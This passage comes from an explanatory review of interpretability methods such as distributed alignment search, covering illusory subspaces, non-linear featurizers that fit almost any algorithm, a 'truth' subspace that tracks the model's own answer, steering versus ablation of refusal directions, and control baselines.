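That figure depends on using a vector with length less than 1. Swapping a subspace requires vectors of length 1, and after rescaling the output is 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the test still doesn't work in the toy network. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so after rescaling both the third neuron and the supposedly illusory direction pass. The example is too small to show whether the test works in a real MLP.

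Their broader point doesn't depend on the example. Natural activations usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful description of what the model represents may include such directions.

They also consider the evidence weak. In their own replication, DAS changed the answer as predicted 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, which they take to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. They add that an edit can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 when the other name has the rest. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of concern in their paper by noting that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three effects of this size could together change the answer. The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is harder to answer.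 DAS trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that returns the source's answer.

Both sides agree that the residual stream holds the position signal, but they disagree about what the MLP direction represents. One can also describe the two-neuron example as two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), that both carry the continent and whose effects normally cancel. Under this description, swapping only one of them reveals a real signal. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP in such a position would contain a cancelling pair. In this argument, they treat MLPs and the residual stream as separate units. The copying network has no such boundary, and they show that rotating its coordinates makes the illusory direction play the role of the third neuron.

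The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to control the output. It also matters less for the comparisons in RAVEL, CausalGym and most of MIB, because they edit the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely there and recommend running DAS there.

Another response is to add a loss to the search that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* does. In the two-neuron example, such a loss would penalise (0, 1), which no city produces. But a strict penalty could also rule out good edits. Swapping the third neuron of the copying network, for example, gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces.

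### When the map is flexible enough to fit anything

The directions above came from linear maps. Non-linear maps create a more general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, one can align almost any network with almost any algorithm and get every swap right. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
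- different inputs have different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can store the value that the algorithm would compute for that input in one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map returns an activation that produces the predicted answer. This construction doesn't depend on how the network normally gets its answers.

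The proof uses only one coordinate for each variable in the algorithm, so limiting the subspace's dimensions does not prevent a wrong explanation. The freedom to fit one comes from the map.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used reversible networks as the maps and tested them on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to name the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm computes the order of the names. The learned maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also worked, though less well, on the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about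 3,000 steps. Linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, even these maps never scored much above 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first object. The non-linear map fitted over 99 percent of 1,000 training examples but no more than 55 percent of 1.28 million, probably because it lacked the capacity to memorize that many. In the name task, the maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test names differed from the training names.

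A featurizer can therefore outscore a rotation without finding a concept that the model stores non-linearly. The tanh featurizer that beat DAS in the BlackboxNLP shared task is much simpler than an eight-layer network, so the theorem alone doesn't justify dismissing its gain. Running the same search on an untrained model would show how much of the gain comes from flexibility.

A high score therefore means little without a limit on the map's capacity. Two ways to set this limit are to count the fitted parameters and to plot the score against the number of layers in the map. Research on probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never settled on a solution, as Sutter and colleagues note, and they know of no principled way to choose the limit. A linear map is a reasonable choice if there is reason to think the model stores the concept linearly, but it doesn't guarantee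 a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and the early DAS experiments had already found that a rotation can steer very wide random networks.

### A "truth" subspace that encodes the model's answer

Even a subspace that the model uses can have the wrong label. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, used DAS on three instruction-tuned language models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether a statement was true, and intervening on it could steer wrong judgements towards the right ones.

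The study then trained probes to find out what the subspace encoded. On held-out examples, a probe for the truth did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own prediction was always right. The subspace therefore encoded which answer the model was about to give. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more accurate by bypassing the subspace.

The swaps could still succeed, because a subspace that holds the upcoming answer controls that answer. If the source prompt supplies "correct" and the hypothesis also predicts "correct", the swap counts as a success under either label. The two labels differ only on examples where the model is wrong. The probe results imply that the model was wrong on many examples. If it had judged 90 percent of the held-out statements correctly, a probe that read its prediction would also have matched the truth 90 percent of the time.

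This limits what an effect score can show. Joshi and colleagues write that interventions support claims about cause and effect, but not necessarily predictions of how the model will behave. Someone who took the subspace for a truth detector would expect it to identify the model's mistakes, but its readings would contain the same mistakes.

### Directions that steer but are not needed

Steering tests whether changing a direction is enough to change behaviour, while removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. An informal experiment from April 2026 ran both tests on refusal and sycophancy, using directions from difference in means and from logistic regression, a standard linear probe. In every case, the behaviour changed steadily as steering got stronger. The table shows whether projecting the direction out of the residual stream reduced the behaviour.

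| Model and behaviour | Difference in means removed | Probe direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced | Reduced |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Rose by 3 points | Reduced |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced | No clear change |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Not reduced | Not reduced at three of four checkpoints |

Neither method was reliably better. Removing a difference-in-means direction may delete an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their length or formality, and leave most of what the model uses. In Gemma-2, the experimenter removed the largest source of variation within each set, then recomputed the direction. Projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

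The model may use a direction even if removing it doesn't change the behaviour. Later layers may restore the missing information, as they do after some attention heads are ablated, or the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. The experiment also covers only two behaviours, so it can't show how often steering and removal give different results.

### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation holds

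An explanation can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others, which an average score hides. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out which inputs it fits:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace, for example with DAS.
3. Swap it between pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked.
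4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

They tested this on GPT-2 small after training it to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between the input's symbols, each true half the time. The trained model was right 99.7 percent of the time. At a position before the end of the prompt, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with about 78 percent accuracy.

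Sorting the inputs explained the remaining 22 percent. The group that fitted consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. A subspace that carried only C would always work when "A and B" is false for both inputs, which is the case for 56 percent of random pairs. It would also always work on the 6 percent where "A and B" is true for both, and half of the time on the rest. Its overall score would be 81 percent, close to the observed score.

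Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at a later position and partially at an earlier one. When they sorted the inputs again for the earlier position, they found A. They recovered the whole formula step by step. They also applied the method to tasks where a model must track which items belong together, and to facts from RAVEL.

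But a group can look well explained for trivial reasons. In the group of inputs where "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so an edit that does nothing scores 100 percent. Searching for groups also makes it easier to find one that an explanation fits. Reporting each group's share of the inputs and its score without intervention would expose both problems, and the classifier helps test whether the grouping extends to new inputs.

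### Removal, held-out inputs and random controls

Removing a subspace exposes directions that can steer the model but aren't necessary for its behavior. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests subspaces in Llama-3.1 70B both by removing them and by keeping only them. But removal doesn't expose the dormant route. In the two-neuron example, projecting the direction (1, 1)/√2 out of the Paris activation gives (−0.5, 0.5), and the dormant neuron again pushes towards "Asia". Swapping or removing the whole component reveals the problem, because neither has any effect. For an MLP, dropping the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero also reveals it.

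Held-out inputs help only if they differ from the training data in the right way. New names exposed the flexible maps, but new sentences with familiar names didn't. Exposing the arithmetic "truth" subspace required examples where the truth and the model's answer differ. No choice of inputs is certain to expose a dormant route, since the direction in GPT-2's MLP worked on both new names and new templates.

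Random controls need to match more than the size of the change. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) compared noise in a 73-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream with noise of the same norm in the remaining dimensions or in all of them. Noise inside the subspace disrupted the model much more than noise outside it. The total size of the noise can't explain this difference, but the noise inside the subspace was also about seven times as strong per dimension. Adding noise to a random 73-dimensional subspace would show whether this concentration matters.

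A random subspace doesn't control for the search that found the real one. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore restricts DAS to a linear map and measures the effect of swaps that bypass the proposed mechanism. It reports only the margin above both that baseline and a random subspace. An untrained copy of the model provides a baseline for the search itself. The eight-layer map's near-perfect score on the trained Pythia model would have no margin above that baseline.
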